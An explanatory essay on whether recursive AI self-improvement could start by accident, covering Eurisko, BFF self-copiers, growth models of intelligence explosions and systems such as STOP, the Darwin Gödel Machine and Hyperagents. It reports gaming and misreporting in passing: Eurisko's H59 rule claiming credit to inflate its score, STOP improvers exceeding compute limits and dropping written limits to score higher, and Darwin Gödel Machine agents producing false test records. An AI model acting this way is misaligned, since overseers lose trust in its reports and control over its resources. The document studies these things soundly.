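Eurisko had this weakness. Each of its rules had a Worth between 0 and 1000, and other things being equal the program chose rules with a higher Worth. One of the first rules it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't see what the rule was doing to earn its score. He eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that the rule did nothing useful.

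Lenat found this kind of fault hard to prevent because the rules had full access to the program's code and could have changed any safeguard he put in place. He eventually added a small layer of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Johnson also describes rules that did little except trigger themselves, which sent the program into endless loops. Another new rule was to delete all machine-made rules because they were terrible. That rule was among the first Eurisko happened to delete, which ended the problem.

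Programs can spread even without a score, if they can copy themselves. In Tierra, an early simulation, programs competed for processor time and memory. They mutated and developed forms of parasitism, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). But Tierra's creator wrote the first self-copying program himself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues asked whether such programs would arise from random code.

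The simulations usually started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs ran in BFF, a simple language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, or epoch, the simulator paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string, ran it, and cut it in half. A program's instructions and data share the same string, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the simulation scored the programs or rewarded copying.

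The researchers detected takeovers with a measure they called high-order entropy. It is the ordinary entropy of the bytes, which depends only on how often each value occurs, minus the compressed size of the whole collection in bits per byte. For random bytes, both numbers are close to 8, so the difference is near zero. If copies of a single program fill the memory, the bytes may still vary, but a compressor needs to store the program only once. The compressed size is then very small, and the difference is large.

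The measure jumped within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs, as self-copying programs took over. When random mutations were switched off and pairings followed a fixed schedule, it jumped in about half of the runs. Only 3 of 1,000 runs lasting 128 epochs showed the change, so the self-copiers were mostly not present at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded from these results that self-copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

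A team including two of the same researchers has since revised this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears, before it spreads. The original process needed about 5 million tested programs on average to produce one. Random strings took 29 million, but only 94,000 when the researchers drew the bytes from a better-chosen mix, with about half of them likely to be instructions. Programs need to interact to spread, so interaction still matters, but it isn't an especially good way to find a self-copier.

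One in 29 million is roughly the chance of guessing three particular bytes correctly, so a self-copier in BFF doesn't need much luck to arise. SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, is much less favourable. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in it by hand had 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. These programs often took over quickly when planted by hand, but none arose from random code in billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, producing them by chance would take about 10<sup>60</sup> attempts. A program that trains better training programs is much longer than 25 bytes, so an accident could at most complete one that people had nearly finished.

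Self-copying programs can get better at copying, because faster or sturdier copiers leave more copies. But *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that *Computational Life* uses a fixed interpreter, the program that reads and carries out the instructions. The programs can rewrite one another but not the rules they run on. A search could improve itself recursively only if computing power went to candidates that produce better candidates, and if candidates could change how the search works. A bug could remove the barrier that stops candidates from changing the search code. It is much harder to see how a bug could supply a measure of whether a candidate's descendants are improving, unless the engineers had already built it.

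### A network that learns how to learn

A network can also acquire a learning procedure that nobody wrote. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on many versions of the same kind of problem. In one experiment, the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. At each step it received its last choice and the resulting reward, and every new round had different machines.

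Because the better machine kept changing, the weights couldn't store the answer. Training produced weights that made the network try both machines, keep track of the results in its internal state and settle on the better one. The researchers then froze the weights, and the network could still learn about new machines, roughly as well as methods mathematicians had designed for the purpose.

Wang's team set out to produce this result, but something similar appeared in language models without anyone programming it in. In 2020, OpenAI found that GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues trained a network on records of another program learning by trial and error. The network learned new tasks within its context window and needed less experience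 than the program that produced the records.

This is the best evidence that an improving process can arise as a by-product of ordinary training. The process doesn't become recursive, because the network holds what it learns in temporary memory, while the learning procedure is in the weights, which don't change during normal use. Clearing the memory at the end of a task removes the new knowledge.

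A programmer could easily forget to clear the memory between tasks, or an agent might keep notes that a later session reads. Knowledge would then build up across tasks or sessions, but the network would still learn in the same way. To start a self-improvement loop, a bug would have to let the network's discoveries change its weights so that it learned faster.

Reinforcement learning already contains a weak form of this loop. The network's actions determine what experience it collects, and the training code uses this experience to change the weights. A network that has learned to explore well may collect more useful data and improve faster. But the reward comes from a fixed set of tasks, and the network has little more to gain once it can solve them.

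### The difference between repeating and improving

A loop can grow very quickly without getting any better at improving itself. When all the BFF programs can meet, a successful self-copier typically takes over at least half of them in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of how many there are. Doubling a single program 17 times gives 131,072 copies. The copies spread quickly because every copy makes more copies, but each copy makes them at about the same rate.

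Eurisko came closest to recursive self-improvement, but it did so while working as intended, not through a bug. Lenat built it to address a problem with an earlier program, AM, which explored mathematics with a fixed set of rules. Johnson reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts among its results fell from 62.5% to under 10%. The old rules no longer suited the new concepts, and Eurisko differed in that it could apply its rules to the rules themselves.

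Eurisko once tried to broaden a useful rule by replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions for using it. The new version met its conditions much more often, but was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived prohibited making that replacement in a rule's conditions. This made Eurisko slightly better at creating rules, which is a tiny step of recursive self-improvement. But it depended on much deliberate design, including records of how well each rule performed.

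The lack of a known accidental example is only moderately strong evidence that such loops don't form. Dharna and colleagues say that researchers rarely document surprising behaviour formally and mostly pass it on as anecdotes. Of the 26 cases they collected, 16 had no earlier written account. Accidental loops may well have formed without anyone describing them, although one that made a system much better would probably have become famous.

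An accidental self-improvement loop is most plausible where people have already built most of it. In an ordinary training job, a wrong file path could add a connection but not the other parts of a loop. A laboratory that automatically edits training code, tests the results and trains new models from the winners already has those parts, and one mistake might remove the last barrier between them. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, had an agent to edit the training code and a test to select its changes, but the agent was separate from the small model it improved. If a bug replaced the agent with the improved model, the loop would be closed, but it would stop almost at once because such a small model would be much worse at programming than the original agent.

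## What would make the loop accelerate instead of dying out?

A self-improvement loop can stall after a few rounds, as Yampolskiy's compiler does. Whether it stalls or accelerates depends on how large each improvement is compared with the one before. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers wrote equations for this and tried to estimate the values in them. They were studying companies that automate AI research on purpose, but the same equations show what an accident would have to change.

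### The gain ratio

The gain ratio, k, is one round's improvement divided by the previous round's, with both measured on a logarithmic scale, where adding 0.05 multiplies capability by about 1.05. If the first round adds 0.05 and k stays constant, the next rounds add 0.05k, 0.05k² and so on. When k is below 1, the total gain approaches 0.05/(1 − k) and never exceeds it.

At k = 0.5, the total is 0.1, so capability rises to about 1.1 times its starting level. At k = 0.9, the total is 0.5, and capability rises to about 1.65 times its starting level. The compiler, whose gains fell from 20% to 3%, has a k of only about 0.16. Loops like these improve the system, but no more than an ordinary repair might.

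At k = 1, every round adds 0.05, and capability doubles about every 14 rounds. A doubling takes about two weeks at one round a day, or about 14 minutes at one round a minute. When k is above 1, each doubling takes fewer rounds than the one before. At k = 1.1, the first takes about nine rounds, the second five and the third three.

### The comparison with Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago from layers of graphite and uranium and started in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms, releasing more. While the reactor was small, each generation of neutrons was smaller than the last, so any burst died away. The team kept adding layers of the same materials, and after the 57th, each generation could be slightly larger than the last. During the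 first run, each generation was about 1.0006 times the size of the one before, and the number of neutrons doubled roughly every two minutes.

Adding one more layer was an ordinary step, but it changed what the reactor could do. The reactor also shows why the length of a round matters. At a ratio of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons appear immediately, and a generation of these lasts about a thousandth of a second. Fewer than 1% appear seconds later, but at such a narrow margin the reaction could not grow without them, so it grew more slowly. If every neutron had appeared at once, the output would have doubled about once a second.

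The comparison fails in several ways. Fermi had measured smaller piles and could calculate in advance roughly which layer would be enough, but nobody has a comparable theory for learning systems. Neutrons are all alike and a short run uses hardly any uranium, whereas a learning system uses up its easiest improvements first, so its k tends to fall as the loop runs. The number of neutrons also corresponds to the size of an improvement, not to capability, so capability already grows exponentially in a self-improvement loop with k = 1, while a reactor with the same ratio runs at constant power.

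### Growth that depends on present capability

The more common model uses continuous time:

dC/dt = aC<sup>p</sup>

Here C is capability, dC/dt is how fast it rises, and the constant a sets the overall pace. The returns exponent p determines how strongly dC/dt depends on the capability already reached. There are three regimes, depending on the value of p.

- If p is below 1, capability keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.
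- If p equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If p is above 1, every doubling is shorter than the last. At p = 2, each takes half as long. The equation then reaches infinity at a definite time, 1/(a(p − 1)C<sub>0</sub><sup>p−1</sup>), where C<sub>0</sub> is the starting capability.

For rounds of equal length with small gains, the two descriptions are related by k ≈ 1 + (p − 1)g, where g is the gain in the current round. With a gain of 0.05, k is about 0.975 at p = 0.5 and about 1.025 at p = 1.5, so a loop that will fade and one that will run away behave much alike at first.

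The infinity comes partly from treating time as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that a real loop runs in steps, since a new system has to exist before it can build the next. A finite number of steps can't produce an infinite result. Suppose that p is 2 and the first day adds 5%. The continuous equation reaches infinity on day 20. With one step a day, capability on day 20 is about 9.6 times its starting value, and it passes 2,000 times that value on day 25.

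Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per round, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero quickly enough. For example, if each round takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of rounds takes only ten times as long as the first round. If the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, growth may still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity. An accident could cause trouble without reaching infinity, because a 2,000-fold rise in 25 days would be enough.

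### What a bug would have to change

Suppose a repair doubles a system's capability but leaves a and p unchanged. If p is 0.5, the repaired system's lead shrinks to 8% by the time the unrepaired system would have grown 100-fold. If p is 1, the repaired system stays twice as capable as the unrepaired one. If p is 1.5, the system would have diverged even without the repair, and the repair shortens the time remaining until then by 29%.

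More computing power raises a. If a doubles, everything happens twice as fast, but growth that was going to slow down still slows down. This applies to the faulty processor core in Gwern's story.

To start a runaway, a bug therefore has to change the regime, either by closing an open loop that is above the threshold once closed, or by raising p from below 1 to above 1. Most of the repairs described earlier do neither, because the repaired system did no research on its own training.

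The equation simplifies by treating p as constant, but p may rise with capability. A system that can hardly program contributes nothing to its own improvement, while a slightly better one may contribute a lot. If so, repairing a bug that had crippled a capability could raise C enough to push p above 1. This is the best argument that such a repair could make the loop accelerate, but it requires that the system already be in a loop and that the repair be large enough to reach that threshold.

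Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a different model but also separates pace from regime. The model's threshold number is R = χa/σ. Here a is the amount by which a better system could speed up research on its successor, not the pace as above. The closure χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the successor. The hardness σ is how quickly further improvements become more difficult. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The overall pace of research doesn't appear in the formula.

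A bug could most easily change the closure, the share of the benefit that reaches the next system. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, a is 3, σ starts at 2 and the closure is one half, so R starts at 0.75. An error that removed every obstacle between a good idea and the next system would raise the closure to 1 and R to 1.5, provided the obstacles had been holding up good changes. If a review step had mostly been stopping bad changes, skipping it would make the next system worse.

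An accident could also join two loops that would each die out alone. Burtsev shows that a group of research organisations can be above the threshold together even though each is below it. The same calculation applies to two automated searches. Suppose each has an R of 0.8, and a misplaced shared folder lets each use the other's discoveries with a strength of 0.3. Their combined R is then 1.1, even though each search would look safe to the people running it.

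In Burtsev's model, even after the loop crosses the threshold, the delay between an improvement and its effect on the next round limits its speed, however much research happens in the meantime. At R = 1.5, a small gain takes at least 1.7 delays to double, or about ten months if the delay is half a year. An overnight takeoff would therefore require a very short delay as well as crossing the threshold.

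### Is AI research above the threshold?

Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a company whose AI systems do all of its AI research on a fixed set of computers. Their report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explains the threshold with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After enough papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, and the same computers can run twice as many researchers.

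Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18. One researcher needs two months for the first, two researchers need three months for the second, and four need four and a half months for the third, so progress dies out. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Improvements become harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

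Eth and Davidson express this as the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, the returns exponent is p = 2 − 1/r. The threshold for both r and p is 1.

A loop below the threshold can still produce large improvements if it starts fast. Eth and Davidson assume for illustration that software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. At r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. But the fast start comes from the equivalent of millions of expert researchers, which a stray experiment wouldn't have.

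In 2026, Davidson and three co-authors extended the theory in a working paper on feedback loops in innovation. Ord explains that they treat A, the efficiency of AI, as a multiplier on computing power, so more efficient AI means more researchers. The returns exponent, p, is then 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once, and it is usually below 1 because they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.8, then p is 1.2 when β is 0.6, and 0.8 when β is 1.

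The same paper also considers algorithms, chips and data building up together and speeding up one another's growth. It puts the strength of each effect into a matrix, a table of numbers. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that combines all the effects, exceeds 1. Ord objects that a model based on efficiency describes an explosion of AI labour rather than of intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make their successors smarter.

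In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the usual model is incomplete because it only counts labour. Under that model, enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of a unit of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do. Both must improve fast enough for the loop to accelerate. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone spread a fixed amount of computing over more tasks without enlarging the workforce.

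Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Both central values are above 1, but the first only slightly. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The speed of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

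Tadepalli also compares the efficiency figure with earlier estimates of r by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The table's last column converts each one into p using the formula above.

| Estimate | Based on | r | Range | Implied p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.07 |
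| Eth and Davidson | several fields of software | none given | 1–4 | 1–1.75 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.17 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.80 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.47 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also apply to a future in which AI does the research and research effort rises in step with software quality. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and if the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without extra people or computing.

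The return to research is estimated at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability is estimated at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The effect of capability on research effort is the least known. For the product of the three to exceed 1, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

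Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using the 16 points gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the start of that period didn't clearly show any benefit to engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration would have required about a twelvefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, and conclude that feedback isn't currently strong enough to reach the threshold, though it seems to be getting stronger.

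This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7% per point, below the 9%. The available data slightly favor a loop somewhat below the threshold over one above it, but they can't rule out either.

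Better measurements might not settle the matter either. Ord argues that returns observed over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, since returns can change later, though he still counts a value above 1 as some evidence for acceleration. This uncertainty makes accidents harder to dismiss, because if deliberate AI research is close to the threshold, a modest unplanned change could push it past. But this applies to a large AI company's research system, with its thousands of experiments and its best models. For a program that does no AI research, the second quantity is zero, so the product is zero too.

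### A fixed allocation of computing power

An accidental loop starts with only the computing power its experiment already has. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. An experiment with a thousandth of that computing power could run hundreds of copies, and it would have to split that power between running them and training their successors.

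Research needs computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists experiments among the reasons software progress might slow. If more AI researchers share the same number of experiments, each additional researcher contributes less. Economists have tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but the results are inconclusive.

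The usual reply is that a loop that improves algorithms can run more trials on the same machines. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have reduced the computing needed for both training and experiments. Again, these savings outpace the growing difficulty of the research only if r is above 1. Good algorithms may also be limited on small machines, since some of the largest known gains appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing available for training. In that case, a loop with a fixed allocation would stop improving once it reached that level.

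An automated search that gives more computing power to its best programs lets them outgrow their original allocation. A program that grows from a thousandth of a cluster to all of it gets a thousand times the computing power, or about ten doublings. But this can happen only once, and afterwards the program is again limited by a fixed, though larger, amount of computing power. Gwern's program gets further only by stealing computing power, which takes skills that a slightly improved search wouldn't necessarily have.

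### The time that each round takes

A change to how a model learns takes effect only after training, not as soon as someone runs the code. Karpathy's small language model trains to the level of GPT-2 in 1.8 hours. If each round took one such run and improved capability by about 5%, capability would double in about 14 rounds, or 25 hours. If each run took three months, doubling would take three and a half years.

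Eth and Davidson expect that acceleration is possible despite the delay, because training could itself become faster as the loop proceeds. Ord doubts that training time can shrink indefinitely. He compares loops whose rounds take decades (such as developing new chip-making machines), months (such as improving the initial training of large models) and seconds. The loops that take seconds change only the scaffold, meaning the instructions and tools around a model. Ord expects a fixed model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly.

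The tradeoff between speed and effect is a serious difficulty for accidental self-improvement. Loops that can run hundreds of rounds overnight change the least, while loops that change a large model's abilities take long enough for people to look at the results. A small model that trains in minutes might avoid this tradeoff, but no known model of that size is good enough at research to improve its own training.

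If only one part of the system can improve, the total gain is limited too. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of its own development but not others. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing and the loop can improve only one. Even if that step comes to need no computing, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. An accidental loop is likely to have this problem, since a single wrong path or permission usually exposes only part of the system.

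### Data and harder improvements

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall argued that data limits how much a program can improve by modifying itself. He treats intelligence largely as the ability to predict, which depends on data and computing power as well as on the algorithm. A program can rewrite its algorithm, but that doesn't give it new facts about the world. As the algorithm gets closer to making the best possible use of its data, rewriting it helps less, and further progress has to come from more data or better hardware.

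This rules out unlimited improvement in a sealed program, but it doesn't show how far present systems are from the limit. People learn language from far less text than language models do, so existing data may well support much better algorithms. Some programs can also make useful data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Ord notes that recent progress has relied heavily on tasks with answers that a computer can check. A loop might become very good at mathematics and programming but improve little at anything else. That would still matter here, because much AI research is programming.

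In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion requires rapid growth to continue for a long time, and that supporters of the hypothesis haven't given good enough reasons to expect this. Ideas generally become harder to find as a field develops. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to one economic study, keeping up that pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

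By Eth and Davidson's measure, however, this example favors acceleration. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. If transistors had been able to do research, r would have been about 5. The toy model also shows that growing difficulty alone doesn't stop a loop. Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to answer, because the estimates of r come from periods when people did the research and may not hold afterward.

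In Burtsev's model, a loop could pass the threshold and still stop, because the hardness σ rises as a line of research approaches its limit and R eventually drops below 1 again. A new method can extend the limit and raise R. A lucky line of code might therefore also pass the regime test by opening up a series of further improvements. The transformer did something like this for language models, but exploiting it took years of deliberate work. The recorded small repairs mostly recovered a gain that was already there and left the next improvement about as hard to find as before.

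## How far have systems built to improve themselves got?

Since 2020, published self-improvement loops have run for more rounds and changed more of their own code, but none has yet shown improvement that speeds up from round to round. Engineers give these deliberate loops help that an accidental one would lack, such as a reliable test and an archive of earlier versions. If deliberate loops stall even with this help, an accidental one will probably stall sooner.

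### A search that began with empty programs

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) asked in *AutoML-Zero* whether a search could invent a machine-learning method from basic mathematics. Each candidate was a program with three parts, which prepared the memory, made predictions and learned from the correct answers. All three started empty, and the search could fill them with instructions from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying two vectors.

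In each cycle, the search discarded the oldest program, picked a few of the others at random and copied the best of them. It then changed the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction. The main experiments used 10,000 processes, each testing thousands of programs a second. A typical five-day run tested roughly ten trillion programs or more.

The search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights. On a test of telling apart two kinds of small picture, its best program scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for a simple network designed by people. But people had fixed the tasks, the list of operations and the rules for copying and changing programs. The search found better learning methods but didn't get better at searching. Its programming language was also too limited to express convolution, a basic part of most image-recognition networks.

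The experiment also gives an idea of how rarely chance alone produces a learning method. For the easy task of fitting a linear formula to data, about one random program in ten million matched a standard method, even after Real and colleagues restricted the programs to the right length and the necessary operations. A bug has better odds because it alters code that already works.

### The same loop with a stronger and a weaker model

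Three years later, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, replaced random changes with suggestions from a language model. They wrote a short program called an improver, which takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts the model for better versions, and returns the best one. Since the improver is also code, they could run it on itself. They scored each new improver by how well the programs it produced could work out which of ten bits determined a label when some of the labels were wrong.

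The average score rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5, where only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes, such as replacing bits of text at random, that did little harm to a short solution but badly damaged the improver's longer code, and the damaged improver then carried out the next round.

The GPT-4 version got better at improving other programs. After four rounds on the original task, Zelikman and colleagues tried one of the better improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the original improver on all of them. On a type of logic puzzle, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. But an improver that is better at these tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues also did not call this full recursive self-improvement, because the model's weights never changed.

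Such a loop can go wrong without anyone intending it. In an early version of the test, one program returned its answers in an array of the wrong shape, so the scoring code counted far more matches than there were questions and reported an accuracy of over 1,000%. The loop would have treated this as an enormous improvement.

The other fault concerned limits on how often a program could call the model. When the code didn't enforce these limits, programs that exceeded them scored higher, so the loop selected those programs. Revised improvers also often left out the written limits to simplify the code. A loop can therefore come to use more computing power just because doing so raises its test scores.

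### Eighty rounds of self-editing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with test scores.

The system started with one coding agent, made from a fixed language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system chose an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks, or an average of four hours per new agent.

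On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, and they had started making several attempts at a problem and using a model to pick the best. These changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, with the first agent solving 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the final agent solving 59.5%.

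The agents could edit their own tools and working methods, but not the model's weights, the tests or the rules for choosing from the archive, which people had fixed in advance. To test whether self-editing mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes to its descendants. Its scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off, while the self-editing version kept improving. This is evidence that later agents were better than the original at making improvements, at least to programming agents.

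Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine have also produced false records of tests, so a measured gain may not be real. The transfer to a different model and to other tests suggests that the main gains were real. The final agent descended from one that appeared in round 56, so the system was still improving late in the run, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer one.

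### AlphaEvolve and Google's own systems

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a search method that has had more practical use. It combines Gemini, Google's language model, with automatic tests. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, and Gemini makes altered copies of the better ones. The user typically supplies the test that scores the programs.

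The user also supplies a description of the problem and a program to start from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve changes the solution to a problem, not its own search method, and it doesn't choose the problem.

Some of those problems are part of building AI. Google reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. If each generation of Gemini made the next one's training 1% shorter, it would take about 70 generations to double the training speed.

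Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that Google regularly uses the system to help design TPUs, its AI chips. One of the system's circuit designs is part of the next generation of these chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own claims, and the update doesn't estimate how much sooner the next Gemini will be ready as a result.

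### Letting the system edit its improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent chose its next change by following a fixed procedure written by people. The procedure was based on the assumption that the agent was a programming agent, which would get better at editing its own code as it got better at the test. An agent that got better at grading essays would not get better at editing its own code as a result.

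*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed procedure for making changes. A hyperagent is one program containing the part that does a task and the part that makes changes, and it can edit either. In the main experiments, people still chose the language model, the tests and the rule for selecting which agents to develop further, and these stayed fixed.

After 80 rounds on Polyglot, the new system had gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. The researchers also ran it for 100 rounds on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores over five runs. A perfect score for paper review is 1.

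| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for programming | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to each task by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents that cannot edit their improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

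The zeros make the progress look greater than it was. The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. An editable improver clearly did better than a fixed one, but the difference between the full hyperagents and the version that people adapted was not statistically significant.

*Hyperagents* also tests directly whether the system got better at making improvements. The researchers froze improvers from the earlier runs and gave each 50 attempts to build agents for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained little or nothing, although this doesn't show how they would have done on programming. Improvers from the hyperagent runs produced large gains. They had acquired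 general methods such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked.

This is the strongest published evidence of a system getting better at improving. But the first grading agent used the wrong format, so some of the gain may have come from correcting that. One better improver also doesn't show that the next will be better by at least as much, as a gain ratio of at least 1 requires. *Hyperagents* reports that gains from one run carried over into later ones, but doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended", which is hard to reconcile with all the parts that people held fixed.

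Other groups have extended the method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. Engineers designed that way of measuring improvement, and a bug alone would be unlikely to produce it.

### Anthropic's figures for its own research

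Published experiments mostly use small budgets and models that were already old when the results appeared. Outsiders have to rely on companies' own reports for work with the best models.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains an AI model. The company reports that the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This is rapid progress on a skill that AI research needs. But the task suits a model unusually well because it has a clear score, and making one piece of code 52 times faster doesn't speed up a whole research programme by the same amount.

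In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure is rough because Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its overall pace. The two findings are compatible. If the 26% took no time at all and the remaining 74% went no faster than before, the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably speeds up some of that 74% too.

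### Has the loop begun?

The Darwin Gödel Machine was still improving after more than 50 rounds. Its creators described it six months before El Louadi (2025) claimed, in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, that every experiment designed to test recursive self-improvement had produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off. El Louadi's stronger objection is that even in evolutionary loops, people define the goal, the range of possible changes and the way of making them. People define all three in AutoML-Zero. Hyperagents can change how they make their changes, but people still choose their goals and tests.

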